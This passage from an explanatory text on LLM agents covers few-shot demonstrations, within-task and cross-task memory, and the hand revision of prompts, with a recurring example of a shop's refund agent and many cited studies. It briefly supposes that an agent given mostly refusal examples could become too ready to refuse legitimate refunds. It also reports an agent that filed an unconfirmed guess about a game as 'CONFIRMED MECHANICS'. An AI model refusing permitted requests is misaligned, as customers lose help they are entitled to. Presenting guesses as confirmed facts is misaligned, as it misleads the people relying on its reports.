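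Zhang and colleagues got a much larger gain from the same training tasks by having the model extract written lessons from its attempts. With those lessons in the context, it solved 76.2% of the main tasks. The training tasks evidently contained useful information that the model didn't get from reading raw examples.

### Examples that mainly fix the format

In mathematics, the case for worked examples has weakened as models have improved. *Revisiting Chain-of-Thought Prompting* (Cheng, Pan and colleagues, 2025) tested open models of up to 72 billion parameters on GSM8K and on MATH, a harder set of problems. The few-shot prompts usually contained eight problems with step-by-step solutions. Every prompt, including the zero-shot one, told the model to reason step by step and to box its final answer using the typesetting language LaTeX.

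Few-shot prompts initially scored highest on GSM8K, partly because the scoring software took the last number in the output as the answer. Without examples, the models often put the right number in the answer box and then wrote something else. When the software took the answer from the box instead, the zero-shot prompt did best. The examples had taught the models to end with the answer, which raised their scores without improving their mathematics.

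To find out which part of an example had this effect, Cheng and colleagues replaced pieces of it with "xxx" and kept the original scoring. Accuracy fell as they masked more. Examples still helped when they masked the question and reasoning and left only the phrase "So the answer is" and the answer. When they masked everything, accuracy fell back to the zero-shot level.

With the scoring corrected, they tried several ways of selecting examples, and also tried using solutions written by stronger models as examples. The better models mostly scored the same as they did with the zero-shot prompt, or lower. Replacing half the words of the examples with "XXX" made little difference to the 72-billion-parameter Qwen2.5, which suggests that the model was largely ignoring them. Older and weaker models, such as LLaMA-2-7B and LLaMA-3.2-1B, gained from the worked solutions. Kirkpatrick and Sterken (2025),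 in *Generics and Default Reasoning in Large Language Models*, found a similarly uneven pattern outside mathematics. They asked 28 models to draw conclusions such as "Tweety flies" from "Birds fly" and "Tweety is a bird", and examples modestly improved some models' accuracy.

### Examples that distract a reasoning model

Examples can also make results worse. In *From Harm to Help*, Wang, Liang and colleagues (2025) tested reasoning models, which write out a long chain of thought before they answer. For each test problem, they searched 114,000 solved problems for the closest matches, with full solutions in the style of the strong model DeepSeek-R1. These conditions should have favoured few-shot prompting.

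All five models did worse with the examples than without them. On AIME 2025, a mathematics competition, one example lowered accuracy by roughly 6% to 16%, and three lowered it by up to 35%. On GPQA Diamond, a set of hard science questions, three examples lowered accuracy by 4% to 8%. AIME has only 30 problems, so its exact figures are unreliable, but accuracy fell for every model on both tests.

For example, one problem involved a row of 16 chairs and ruled out choosing three chairs in a row. The matching example ruled out choosing even two adjacent chairs. The model applied the example's stricter rule and so solved the wrong problem. It could instead have borrowed the example's method of listing the forbidden patterns one by one.

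Wang and colleagues then had the model compare the example with the new problem and write down which techniques carried over. The model solved the problem using these notes, with the example's solution removed. OpenAI's GPT-4.1 scored 48% on AIME with this procedure, up from 34% without examples. The example had contained useful information, but seeing the full solution had made it too easy for the model to copy the wrong parts.

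### Correct examples that lower accuracy

In *When Correct Demonstrations Hurt*, Qiu, Peng and colleagues (2026) tested whether examples are safe as long as they are correct. They edited the examples' inputs and made sure that every answer was still right for the edited input.

Their simplest task was to label sentences from film reviews as positive or negative. The prompt stated the task and gave 32 examples. The researchers replaced anywhere from none to all of the examples with edited versions. For example, a positive sentence became "I can't say, given my experience, that this film is wonderful", with the label changed to negative. They ran each condition with 100 random selections and tested the models on ordinary sentences.

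With all 32 examples edited, Llama-3.1-8B's accuracy fell from 98.2% to 66.0%, and LLaMA-2-7B's fell from 96.4% to 56.9%, not far above the 50% expected from guessing. The largest models in the newer Gemma-4 and Qwen3.5 families were almost unaffected. As a control, the researchers replaced examples with neutral statements such as "The sun rises in the east." This lowered accuracy only slightly, so having fewer normal examples doesn't fully explain the loss.

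Qiu and colleagues explain the drop by what a model infers from the examples as a group. If most of them contain a negation that reverses the meaning, the model may treat the reversal as part of the task and apply it to sentences that have no negation. Whether an example is correct depends on that example alone, but its usefulness depends on the other examples and on the tasks to come. For a set of demonstrations D, they define the usefulness of one demonstration d as

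U(d) = R(D without d) − R(D)

where R is the error rate on the tasks of interest. A correct example has negative usefulness if removing it would reduce the errors.

They also tested logic puzzles with eight worked examples. Here the edits left the solution and answer alone, but added distracting facts and shuffled the premises. The accuracies on the hardest puzzles show how to interpret the word "hurt":

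| Model | No examples | Eight original examples | Eight edited examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 53.0% | 57.8% | 51.9% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 56.5% | 74.5% | 67.6% |
| Gemma-4-4B | 61.5% | 70.2% | 70.0% |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 82.0% | 87.1% | 86.6% |
| Gemma-4-31B | 87.3% | 85.9% | 84.6% |

Qwen2.5-14B scored about 7 points lower after the edits, but still 11 points higher than with no examples. Most of these models did better with awkward examples than with none, and better still with clean ones. Gemma-4-31B was an exception and did slightly better with no examples than even with clean ones.

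The study didn't test agents, but the problem could easily arise for them. If a harness keeps every trajectory that passes its tests, it has checked only for correctness. If the shop saved mostly disputed cases, its agent might see one justified refusal after another and become too ready to refuse.

*Absurd World* (2026) also found that examples consistently lowered the scores of cheap, expensive and reasoning models on puzzles that change the ordinary rules of a familiar situation. The researchers weren't sure why. It may be partly because the reasoning models had scored 100% without examples, so their scores could only fall.

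### Examples from other worlds

*Few-Shot Demonstrations Elicit the Use of In-Context World Representations in LLMs* (Matsutani, Kojima and colleagues, September 2026) reported a large benefit from examples on a task that looks closer to an agent's work. The model has to work out the layout of an unfamiliar environment and then use that knowledge to act.

In the main task, each square of a hidden grid holds a fruit. The model reads a sequence of fruits from a random walk between neighbouring squares, such as "avocado, mango, strawberry". It then sees several pairs in which the second fruit lies two squares to the right of the first, and has to complete a new pair. Models do badly without demonstrations. Each demonstration consists of a walk, pairs and an answer from another grid, where the fruits are in different places, so the model can't copy the answer.

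Demonstrations improved accuracy in all nine models tested, six open and three commercial. The commercial models ran with reasoning switched off or set to low, and one of them, GPT-6.1-Terra, exceeded 80% accuracy with 32 demonstrations. In tests on Qwen3 models, examples with only the walks, only the pairs, or walks with random answers helped much less, because the models needed to see observations together with matching answers.

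Some of the improvement came from ruling out fruits already named in the prompt. On a 4 × 4 grid, the pairs and the question name 13 of the 16 fruits, and the answer is always one of the other three, so a model that guesses among those three is right a third of the time. To measure how much this helped, Matsutani and colleagues shuffled the walk in the final question, which removes the information about the layout. Small Qwen3 models did almost as well as before, so they were relying largely on elimination. The commercial models did clearly worse, so they had been using the layout.

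The researchers also examined the internal activity of the Qwen3 models and could read the grid's layout from it equally well with and without demonstrations. But erasing that information hurt predictions more when the prompt contained demonstrations. So the model had worked out the layout either way, and the demonstrations led it to use the layout more. Brown and colleagues left open whether examples teach a model something new or bring out what it can already do. Here the demonstrations seem mostly to have brought out an existing ability.

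More demonstrations also led to more correct steps on web pages. The researchers used 177 tasks, with 1,373 steps in total, from Mind2Web, a collection of recorded tasks on real websites. The demonstrations came from other websites. At each step, the model received the page, the goal and the correct actions so far, and chose the next action from a list. The test measured only single steps, and the model received the correct history even after a wrong choice, so its mistakes didn't build up as they would in a real run. Some of the gain may have come from learning to answer with a letter and an action in the required format.

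### When examples help

Much of the disagreement between these studies comes from how much the models had already learned about the tasks. A good 2025 model had seen many school mathematics problems in training, so eight more solutions added almost nothing except the format of the answer. GPT-4o had much less relevant information in AppWorld, where it had to find the right functions among 457. One trajectory showed it how to do this, and the agent then needed about 15 steps instead of 22. This also explains why weaker models gain more from examples on the same problems. It also means that any text with the missing information might work, as the written lessons of Zhang and colleagues did.

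The effect of an example also depends on whether copying from it would give the right result. Similar examples helped in AppWorld and hurt on AIME. Two AppWorld tasks that read alike often require the same function calls in the same order, so an agent that copies the procedure will usually be right. Two competition problems can share most of their wording but differ in the one condition that decides the answer. The fruit grids are an intermediate case, where the agent can reuse the procedure but never the answers.

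The studies also differ in how much their models reason. Wang and colleagues gave examples to models that reason at length, while Matsutani and colleagues mostly made their models answer at once. Examples may replace some of a model's own reasoning, which would hurt results when the model reasons better without them. *AliceAI-Foundation-80B-A3B-Base* (2026), a report on a model without instruction tuning, fits this explanation. Longer worked solutions in the prompt generally improved results on a standard mathematics test, but on harder problems examples could limit how long the model reasoned, so its developers left them out. Anthropic likewise reports that examples constrain its newer models. None of these experiments varied the task and the amount of reasoning separately, so it is hard to tell how much each contributes.

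When an agent copies a function call from an example and it doesn't fit, the software often returns an error and the agent can try something else, whereas a model that gives a wrong answer to a competition problem gets no error message. This may partly explain why demonstrations did so well in AppWorld, though nobody has tested it directly.

The shop's agent could issue a wrong refund without any error message, because the refund tool pays out on every order number. If the only example in the prompt ended in a refund, an agent that copied the outcome would also refund the kettle that arrived 49 days ago. The developer could guard against this by including one refund and one refusal that differ mainly in the delivery date. A current model probably doesn't need either example, since it can subtract two dates and call a tool from its description. Examples would help more if the order records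 were confusing, for instance if they listed dispatch and delivery dates under similar names. Even then, the developer should first try explaining the difference in a sentence, which would add far fewer tokens to every call than the examples would.

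## Agents that keep a memory and agents that do not

People use "memory" for three things in an agent. It can mean the history of the current task, hₜ in the loop formula, which by the third call of the shop's agent includes the kettle refund it has already made. It can mean a record that the harness carries from one attempt or task to the next, such as a summary of last week's refund requests. It can also mean notes that the agent writes to files and reads back later, in the same task or another one.

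Let m stand for text from earlier attempts or tasks that the harness places in the context. The loop formula then becomes

rₜ₊₁, aₜ₊₁ ~ P(· | c, m, hₜ)

In this formula, notes from earlier tasks are part of m if the harness loads them when a task begins. If the agent has to open the notes file itself, the contents are added to hₜ as an observation.

### What a strictly memory-free agent cannot do

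A strictly memory-free agent has neither m nor the history hₜ. If we ignore thoughts, it draws each action from P(a | c, oₜ), where oₜ is the latest observation. An agent with a history draws from P(a | c, hₜ) instead.

An agent does not need a history if it can see everything relevant, as was nearly true of the kettle request. Montúfar, Ghazi-Zahedi and Ay (2015), in *Geometry and Determinism of Optimal Stationary Control*, cite a well-known result that in a finite environment whose full state the agent can observe, some fixed rule that maps each state to an action does as well as any strategy with memory.

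An agent without memory has trouble when two situations look the same but need different actions. Suppose it has to steer a cart through a building with two identical junctions. It must turn left at the first and right at the second, and a wrong turn ends the task. The prompt explains all of this, but the observation at both junctions is "You are at a junction."

The memory-free agent reads the same text at both junctions, so its probability of turning left, q, is the same at both. If the agent is deterministic, q is 1 or 0. An agent that always turns left fails at the second junction, and one that always turns right fails at the first, so a deterministic agent never succeeds.

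An agent that chooses at random turns left at the first junction with probability q and right at the second with probability 1 − q. The software makes the two draws separately, so the probability of success is

q(1 − q) = 1/4 − (q − 1/2)²

The square is never negative, so the agent succeeds at most a quarter of the time, and it reaches that maximum when q = 1/2. An agent with a history can succeed every time by following the rule "left if I have not turned yet, otherwise right", because its history contains no turn at the first junction and a left turn at the second.

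Better wording can't raise the memory-free agent's limit, because any change to the prompt changes q equally at both junctions. Letting the model think before it acts doesn't help either, because it thinks from the same context each time, so the overall chance of turning left is the same at both junctions. The limit also falls quickly as the task gets longer. With n identical junctions that each need a different action, the probabilities of the n actions add up to at most 1, so their product is at most (1/n)ⁿ, which is 1/27 for three junctions and 1/256 for four.

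Game theory has a similar example. In Arbital's *Absent-Minded Driver dilemma*, a driver should pass one junction and turn off at the next, but can't tell them apart. Passing both junctions is less bad for the driver than turning too early, so the driver should continue with a probability above one half. Montúfar and colleagues note that when an agent sees only part of the state, the best memory-free strategies generally involve choosing at random.

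The cart agent needs to remember only that it has already turned once, not its whole history. *Decision-Making Under Uncertainty* (2023) describes the general form of such a summary, called a belief, which gives the probability of each state the environment could be in, based on all the observations and actions so far. A harness can therefore condense a long history without necessarily making the agent worse, provided the summary keeps what later decisions depend on.

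### Files, retrieved examples and short windows

A file can get around the limit. Suppose the harness still shows the model only the prompt and the latest observation, but the agent can read and write one file. It could follow four fixed rules:

- At a junction, open the file.
- If the file is empty, write "turned left" in it.
- After writing, turn left.
- If the file already contains "turned left", turn right.

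Each rule depends only on the latest observation, yet the agent succeeds every time. P(a | c, oₜ) still describes each call to the model, but the agent and its file together have a memory. An experimenter who wants a memory-free agent therefore has to wipe its files as well as its context. A file the agent can only read, such as a copy of the shop's refund policy, doesn't provide this memory, because its contents are the same at both junctions.

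A retrieved trajectory can be both memory and a demonstration. Suppose the harness retrieves last week's toaster refusal from the shop agent's own records and shows it to the agent before the kettle request. The text pairs another task with a correct solution, so K = 1, and it comes from the agent's past, so m is not empty. The trajectories that the AppWorld agent produced for itself are also both. If a developer had made up the toaster case, it would only be a demonstration. A saved lesson such as "check the delivery date before promising a refund" would be memory but not a demonstration, because it doesn't pair a task with a solution.

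Most agents that papers call memory-free keep a history within each task. In *ReasoningBank* (Ouyang, Yan and colleagues, 2025), the "memory-free" agents carry nothing from one task to the next, but they work in the ReAct style, with a history of the current task. *Just-in-Time Memory* (Zhou, Li and colleagues, 2026) compares its system with a "no-memory" agent that, on two of the three benchmarks, could see only its last three observations and actions. With a window like that, the cart agent would succeed if its first turn were still visible at the second junction. Otherwise, the limit of 1/4 would apply again unless something else in the context, such as the step counter in Zhou and colleagues' prompts, distinguished the two junctions.

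### What happens when an agent loses its history

A bug caused this problem in Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, in 2026. Claude Code normally keeps the model's reasoning in the history so that the model can later see why it made an edit or called a tool. According to Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports*, engineers released a change on 26 March to make it cheaper to resume old sessions. The software was supposed to clear the old reasoning once if a session had been idle for more than an hour. Because of the bug, it kept clearing all but the latest block of reasoning on every turn for the rest of the session.

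If a user sent a message while the agent was using a tool, the agent lost even its reasoning for the current job. It kept working, but with less and less record of why it had chosen its earlier actions. Users complained that it forgot things, repeated itself and made odd choices of tool. Anthropic also believes the fault made some users reach their usage limits sooner, because the shortened history no longer matched the text the service had stored for reuse.

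Engineers fixed the bug on 10 April. Code reviews and automated tests had missed it, partly because it affected only sessions that had been idle. Two unrelated experiments also made it harder to reproduce. The episode doesn't show how much worse the agent became. Users' complaints had several causes, since Anthropic had also lowered the model's default reasoning effort from 4 March to 7 April and added a harmful word-limit instruction on 16 April.

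OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) measures a similar loss. ARC-AGI-3 consists of puzzle games without instructions, and it scores agents by comparing their use of actions with people's. The official harness discarded the model's private reasoning after each action and dropped the oldest messages once the context passed 175,000 characters. GPT-5.6 Sol could still see its recent moves with brief notes on them, but it had to work out the game again at every step. It scored 13.3% on the public games.

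When OpenAI kept the reasoning and summarised old messages instead of dropping them, the score rose to 38.3% and the model produced about a sixth as many output tokens. OpenAI has an interest in a harness that suits its models, and the main comparison changes both settings at once. But the result fits the complaints about Claude Code, where an agent also lost its reasoning while keeping most of the record of its actions.

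ARC Prize, which runs the benchmark, later did its own comparison of two kinds of memory. *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, from September 2026, reports that the model scored 62.7% when it could carry forward only notes that it chose to keep. With its reasoning preserved and long conversations condensed, it scored 98.6% at the same effort setting and cost about a third less. The gap was much wider at medium effort, where the model scored 38.6% with notes alone and 98.4% with the other method. Apparently the notes left out much of what the model later needed.

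These differences make it hard to compare models. According to The Decoder, François Chollet of ARC Prize said that using different settings for different providers creates "a potential parity issue" but is acceptable if testers clearly report the settings and the cost.

### Lessons carried from one task to the next

*Reflexion* (Shinn, Berman and colleagues, 2023) was an early system that let an agent carry a record from one attempt at a task to the next. After a failure, a model read the trajectory and wrote a short reflection on what had gone wrong and what to do instead. The harness added this text to the context for the next attempt and kept at most three reflections, because context windows were small.

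On the ALFWorld household chores, a GPT-3 agent with reflections completed 130 of 134 tasks over a series of retries. An agent that retried without reflections stopped improving after six or seven rounds and ended up 22 percentage points behind. On questions about Wikipedia articles, adding a reflection improved accuracy by 8 points more than showing the agent only its last trajectory.

These results show that written reflections help an agent correct a failed attempt. They don't show that the agent gets better at new tasks, because a reflection could record which drawers were empty in that simulated house.

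Ouyang and colleagues designed ReasoningBank to carry lessons from one task to another. After each task, a model judges from the trajectory whether the agent succeeded, without access to the correct answer. It then writes several lessons, drawing strategies from successes and warnings from failures. Each lesson has a title, a one-sentence description and a few lines of advice. When a new task arrives, the harness finds similar past tasks and adds their lessons to the system prompt.

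On WebArena, a set of tasks on simulated websites, ReasoningBank raised the success rate of Gemini 2.5 Flash from 40.5% to 48.8%, Gemini 2.5 Pro from 46.7% to 53.9%, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet from 41.7% to 46.3%. Another method, which showed the agents raw records of past attempts, gained only about 1 to 2 percentage points. On a set of real software bugs, ReasoningBank raised Gemini 2.5 Pro's success rate from 54.0% to 57.4%.

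The judge was right only 72.7% of the time in the shopping tasks, so the system must have drawn some lessons from failed runs that the judge had marked as successes. In simulations, Ouyang and colleagues found similar results for any judge that was between 70% and 90% accurate. General advice may often be sound even when the run that prompted it failed.

### Just-in-Time Memory

A system that writes its lessons at the end of a task has to guess what future tasks will need. Suppose the shop's agent handles a late refund request from a customer who also has two accounts. It might store a lesson about the 30-day limit but nothing about handling two accounts, which is what it needs to help a customer the next week.

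Zhou and colleagues put off this decision until the next task arrives. Their system, published in September 2026, works in four steps:

1. The harness finds the three stored trajectories whose task descriptions share the most distinctive words with the new task.
2. A separate model, the curator, reads these trajectories and the new task and writes a short briefing.
3. The agent attempts the task with the briefing in its context.
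4. The agent's model judges the attempt, and the harness stores the full trajectory if the verdict is success. It throws the briefing away.

The same trajectory can therefore lead to different briefings. In one example, the curator used the record of a past task to explain how to heat a potato before putting it in the fridge. For a task about putting a newspaper on a sofa, it used the same record to give advice about placing objects.

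This design also makes the curator easier to train, because each briefing is used at once and the agent's success or failure provides immediate feedback. A stored lesson might not be used until many tasks later. During training, the curator wrote eight briefings for each practice task, and the agent tried them all. The training algorithm then adjusted the curator's weights to make the more successful briefings more likely, while the agent's weights stayed fixed.

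The table gives the share of tasks completed on ALFWorld and on WebShop, a simulated online shop where the agent has to buy a product that matches a description. The small model Qwen3-8B wrote all the lessons and briefings.

| Benchmark and agent's model | No memory | ReasoningBank | Just-in-Time, untrained curator | Just-in-Time, trained curator |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ALFWorld, Qwen3-8B | 47.9% | 55.7% | 60.5% | 77.4% |
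| ALFWorld, Gemini 2.5 Pro | 66.4% | 71.4% | 80.0% | 86.2% |
| ALFWorld, GPT-5.4 | 62.6% | 69.8% | 79.3% | 86.7% |
| WebShop, Qwen3-8B | 9.8% | 11.4% | 11.7% | 32.8% |
| WebShop, Gemini 2.5 Pro | 38.4% | 38.0% | 44.4% | 50.5% |
| WebShop, GPT-5.4 | 32.6% | 29.5% | 39.3% | 45.4% |

With a trained curator, the agents beat those without memory by 12 to 30 percentage points. ReasoningBank does better when a stronger model writes its lessons. With GPT-5.4 in both roles, it reached 77.9% on ALFWorld, compared with 83.3% for an untrained Just-in-Time curator that also used GPT-5.4.

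The results were less impressive for customer service. On τ²-bench, a successor to *τ-bench*, GPT-5.4's overall success rate rose from 65.0% to 75.6%, but nearly all of the gain came from telephone and internet support, which rose from 50.2% to 72.6%. None of the memory methods clearly helped on the airline and retail tasks. The shop's agent, likewise, probably has little to learn from past requests beyond what its policy and tools already provide.

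The two teams got different results on whether failures are useful. In the shopping part of WebArena, ReasoningBank scored 49.7% when it learned from both failures and successes, and 46.5% when it learned from successes alone. Zhou and colleagues found that, with an untrained curator, storing failed trajectories labelled as failures lowered success by 1.5 to 3.4 points. Perhaps a failure is useful once a model has turned it into a warning, but a curator that reads the raw record may copy some of the mistakes.

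The no-memory figures need some care. For Qwen3-8B, they match those in an earlier paper on a system called SkillOS, but that paper didn't fully specify its settings. When Zhou and colleagues ran the agent themselves, it completed 42.1% of the ALFWorld tasks with thinking on and 34.5% with it off, compared with the published 47.9%.

On WebShop, they came close to the published result only after adding a paragraph of search advice to the prompt. The advice was to search for a short product name, leave colour, size and price for the product page, and shorten any query that returned nothing. With it, the no-memory agent completed 8.6% of tasks, slightly below the published 9.8%.

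The advice doesn't explain the jump to 32.8%, since the no-memory agent had it too. But Zhou and colleagues adjusted the advice to keep that agent's result at or below a published number, rather than to find out how well a memory-free agent could do. Some of what the trained curator put in its briefings was general procedure that a developer could write into a zero-shot prompt, such as taking a bowl to the desk lamp to examine it under the light. It is unclear how much of the advantage would remain against the best memory-free prompt, at least for this small model. The agents with Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5.4 ran without the extra advice.

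### Notes that agents choose for themselves

In both of these systems, the harness saves and retrieves the record automatically. Agents do much worse when they have to decide what to save. *Continual-ARC* (Lenton, Arif and Mahmood, 2026) gave agents 200 coloured-grid puzzles based on 25 hidden rules. Each rule came up eight times, always with a new grid. The agents paid for every wrong answer and every worked example they requested, so a good note about a rule would save them money the next time that rule came up.

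To isolate the effect of the notes, the researchers repeated each run with the agent's saved state wiped before every puzzle. On a final test with new grids for the same rules, notes reduced the cost by 25% for GLM-5.3 Flash. Notes did not measurably reduce the cost for the smaller Qwen3.5-9B, or for GPT-6 Luna in any of three harnesses. A simple program that stored each worked example and showed it again, without notes, reduced the cost by 37% for Qwen3.5-9B and 44% for GLM-5.3 Flash.

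The stored files showed that GLM-5.3 Flash wrote down a rule for every puzzle type. But its harness displayed only six notes at a time and chose them without information about the next puzzle, so the right note reached the model on 40 of 154 occasions. In the same harness, notes survived a session only if the agent marked them as global. The prompt explained this, but GPT-6 Luna never marked any.

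Lenton and colleagues then told the agents to write a program for each rule, test it on the examples, save it and reuse it. Savings rose to 74% for GLM-5.3 Flash and to between 62% and 72% for GPT-6 Luna. So these agents could keep useful notes but mostly didn't without detailed instructions. Even with them, the notes didn't measurably help on puzzles with new rules.

Notes can also preserve mistakes. *Tracing the Thoughts of a Coding Agent Playing ARC-AGI-3* (2026) describes an agent that kept its memory in prose and condensed 2,416 entries into 106. The agent had inferred from a bar on the screen that it could make only a limited number of moves. It filed this inference under the heading "CONFIRMED MECHANICS" and treated it as fact from then on. A later version wrote the game's rules as small programs that it could run against the recorded moves, so a mismatch showed that a rule needed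 revising.

In *No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents*, Frieder (2026) had agents record the rules they had confirmed and the ideas they had ruled out in files that persisted across context windows. The system scored 75.56 on the public ARC-AGI-3 leaderboard, though Frieder attributes the score to a combination of many design choices.

### Reasons to leave memory out

Experimenters can have good reasons to leave out memory even where it would raise an agent's success rate. Agents that start every task from the same context carry nothing from one test run to the next, so an experimenter can treat the runs as independent trials. With memory, the order of the tasks affects the results. Zhou and colleagues therefore averaged over three or four random orders, and some scores still varied by several points.

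Failures are also easier to reproduce without memory. If the shop's agent starts each request with an empty memory, a developer investigating a wrong refund needs only the prompt, the customer's messages and the state of the database. If the agent keeps notes, the developer also needs the notes exactly as they were at that moment. The agent's output can vary between runs, so the developer may still have to run the request several times.

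A deterministic memory-free agent would be more predictable still, because it always responds to the same observation in the same way. *Memoryless Policy Iteration for Episodic POMDPs* (2025), a paper on planning with incomplete information, describes deterministic strategies as particularly appealing where predictability and safety are essential. The drawback is the kind of failure that the cart agent runs into at the second junction.

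Memory makes each call more expensive because it adds text, but it can also reduce the number of steps, which weakens the argument against it on cost. On ALFWorld with GPT-5.4, ReasoningBank raised the agent's input from 9,000 to 19,700 tokens per task. With the trained Just-in-Time curator, the input was only 9,800 tokens, because the briefings were short and the agent finished in 11.6 steps instead of 17.8. These figures leave out the curator's own call. The ARC-AGI-3 results suggest that discarding the history within a task can cost more than keeping it, because the model has to repeat its reasoning.

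Leaving out memory between tasks also stops errors from building up. If the shop's agent wrongly concluded that kettles were exempt from the 30-day limit and saved this as a lesson, it could repeat the mistake with every later customer. The harness might then store those refunds as successes, which would make the lesson look better supported. A memory-free agent might make the same error, but that wouldn't make it more likely to repeat the error the next day. Notes can also carry one customer's details into another's conversation, a risk that Lenton and colleagues raise for systems that learn from several users.

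The shop would probably do best to keep the full history within each request and carry nothing over between customers. If the agent keeps making the same mistake, the developer can add a sentence to the system prompt and test whether it helps.

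## Revising a prompt by hand

Nobody can read a prompt and calculate what an agent will do with it. A developer who wants different behaviour has to change the words, run the agent again and look at the results. One round of this work has six steps:

1. Run the agent on a set of tasks with known right outcomes.
2. Read the transcripts (the trajectories of those runs), starting with the failures.
3. Name the failure by describing what the agent did wrong.
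4. Change one thing in the prompt.
5. Run the agent again on every task, including the ones it got right before.
6. Keep the change if the results are better overall, and undo it if they are not.

Suppose the shop's order records start to list both the date an order left the warehouse and the date it arrived. On 20 June the developer runs the agent on 20 past requests, and it handles 17 correctly. In two of the three failures, it wrongly refused a refund. One transcript contains the observation "blender, $50, sent 18 May, delivered 24 May", followed by the thought that 18 May was 33 days ago, which is over the limit. The agent should have counted from the delivery date, which was only 27 days ago.

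"Counts from the sending date" is a better name for this failure than "refuses too often" because it points to a specific correction. A developer who chose "refuses too often" might tell the agent to be more generous, and it might then refund orders past the 30-day limit. The developer can also use the better name to predict which other requests will go wrong, namely those about orders that were sent more than 30 days ago and arrived within the past 30. The developer adds one sentence to the prompt: "Count the 30 days from the date marked 'delivered'."

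On the second run, the agent gets both refunds right but fails a request it passed before. That customer's parcel got lost, so the record has no delivery date. The agent used to count from the sending date and issue the refund. Now it replies that it can't refund an order without a delivery date. The score is 18 out of 20, so the developer keeps the new sentence and starts another round to deal with lost parcels. A developer who reran only the two failed requests would have missed the new mistake.

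The rise from 17 to 18 could also be luck, since an agent's actions vary from run to run. If the developer had added a paragraph about politeness at the same time, they couldn't tell from the second run which change caused the new refusal.

### Five prompts for Dungeons and Dragons

Researchers usually publish only their final prompt, but *Does Reasoning Help LLM Agents Play Dungeons and Dragons?* (Delafuente, Honraopatil and Martin, 2025) records five successive versions and the reasons for each change.

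The model reads the state of a fight, including each character's health, weapons and spells, along with the players' recent dialogue. It writes one command for Avrae, a program that runs the game's rules in a chat room. For example, a command beginning "!cast" casts a spell at a target. The researchers used 4,071 situations from real games and two 8-billion-parameter models built on LLaMA-3.1. Instruct had ordinary instruction tuning, and R1-Distill was a reasoning model. They did not run the commands, so the experiment tests a single step of an agent's work.

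The most informative measure was the share of commands that named only weapons, spells and targets that existed in the situation:

| Prompt | Contents | Instruct | R1-Distill |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | The format of an attack, one sample attack and an instruction to reason step by step | 55% | 45% |
| 2 | Prompt 1 plus the format of a spell, a sample spell, rules for choosing weapons, spells and targets, and a note that the samples are not relevant to the current game | 87% | 72% |
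| 3 | Prompt 2 without the instruction to reason step by step | 92% | 74% |
| 4 | Prompt 2 without the samples and the note about them | 87% | 74% |
| 5 | Prompt 1 without the sample | 62% | 48% |

(The researchers call the last two prompts zero-shot. The samples in the others are bare commands without a game situation, so under the definition K = 0 all five are zero-shot.)

The first revision came from reading a transcript. The character was a badly injured witch with two attacks and 18 spells, and the human player had cast a spell. R1-Distill also considered a spell but chose a dagger, reasoning that "the user's example used an attack, so maybe she wants to attack". The scores alone wouldn't have shown this reasoning. Both models already scored about 99% on a separate check of the commands' format.

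Prompt 2 raised the scores by 32 and 27 percentage points, but it changed several things at once. Prompts 4 and 5 help to separate the effects of those changes, because both lack samples and they differ mainly in the spell format and the rules for choosing. Their scores differ by 25 points for Instruct and 26 for R1-Distill, so the fuller instructions probably produced most of Prompt 2's gain.

The samples helped little. Removing them from Prompt 2 left Instruct's score unchanged and raised R1-Distill's by 2 points, while removing the single attack from Prompt 1 raised Instruct's score by 7 points and R1-Distill's by 3. Prompts 2 and 3 offer the cleanest comparison because they differ by one sentence. Deleting "Reason step by step and provide your final answer" raised Instruct's score by 5 points and R1-Distill's by 2.

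The researchers also calculated how many words each command shared with the one the human player had typed, but relying on this measure could have led them to keep a worse prompt. On one version of it, R1-Distill scored 0.256 with Prompt 1 and 0.215 with Prompt 3, although Prompt 3 produced far more usable commands. Word overlap is a poor guide because many different moves can be sensible in the same situation. The main measure also fails to detect some bad moves, since a command can name a real spell and a real target and still be foolish.

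### How practitioners test their changes

Few people who revise prompts at work test them on thousands of cases. Lee and Kahng (2025), in *Data-Prompt Co-Evolution*, interviewed five practitioners building products such as banking chatbots and summaries of call-centre conversations. All of them described the work as never-ending, and one had spent two months doing nothing but adjusting prompts. When colleagues or early users found an unexpected case, the practitioner would add a rule to the prompt and try a few inputs.

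The practitioners routinely tested prompts with what Lee and Kahng call a gut-check, reading a handful of outputs and judging whether the new version seemed better. At one company, three developers spent an hour or two entering about 100 queries and settled on the system prompt if the results looked good. Formal tests, with labelled cases and numerical scores, took so much labour that another practitioner's team ran them only about once a month. Between those tests, the team could not reliably tell whether its changes were helping.

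A person who keeps adjusting a prompt until it works on the same few inputs has shown only that it works on those inputs. In *From Prompt Engineering to Programmatic Prompting*, Dingler (2026) compares this to overfitting in machine learning, where a model fits its training examples closely but does badly on new ones.

Cost is one reason people don't test more. Programmers can rerun the tests of ordinary software almost for free, but every test of a prompt uses a model, so the bill grows with the number of cases, repeats and calls per run. If the shop's developer ran 20 requests five times each, at three calls per run, every revision would require 300 calls, whereas judging it by instinct takes seconds.

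Experience doesn't seem to make up for the missing tests. Dingler cites a study of 20 professional developers by Liang and colleagues, in which even people who had written dozens of prompts could not reliably predict how a model would behave. Developers also want better records of what they changed. *Understanding Developer Information Needs for Software with Embedded Natural Language Prompts* (2025) reports a survey in which 66% of respondents said help comparing two versions of a prompt would be useful for debugging.

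Lee and Kahng built a tool that adds each failure to a permanent test set. In the shop example, the developer would mark the blender refusal as wrong and explain why. The tool would then generate three similar requests for the developer to label, propose a new line for the prompt, and rerun every case collected so far. A language model first grades the new answers, and the developer can change its grades.

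The tool also looks for failures that nobody has reported yet. Lee and Kahng tested this feature on simulated content-moderation policies. When they asked a model for typical user messages, only 3% exposed a mistake, compared with 50% when they asked for messages that would make the system fail. Their own method, which looks for cases that the current prompt leaves ambiguous, reached 64%. Testing a prompt only on ordinary inputs may therefore make it look much better than it is.

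In a trial with 16 people, those who used the tool built larger test sets and wrote more detailed instructions than those who used a simpler one. Larger test sets are clearly useful, but the value of more detailed instructions depends on the model, as Anthropic found in 2026 with Claude Code.

### A word limit that passed its tests

Before releasing Claude Opus 4.7, Anthropic adjusted Claude Code's system prompt because the new model tended to write at length. One addition told the agent to "keep text between tool calls to ≤25 words" and to limit final responses to 100 words unless the task required more detail. Anthropic tested the change internally for several weeks, found no loss of quality, and released it with the model on 16 April.

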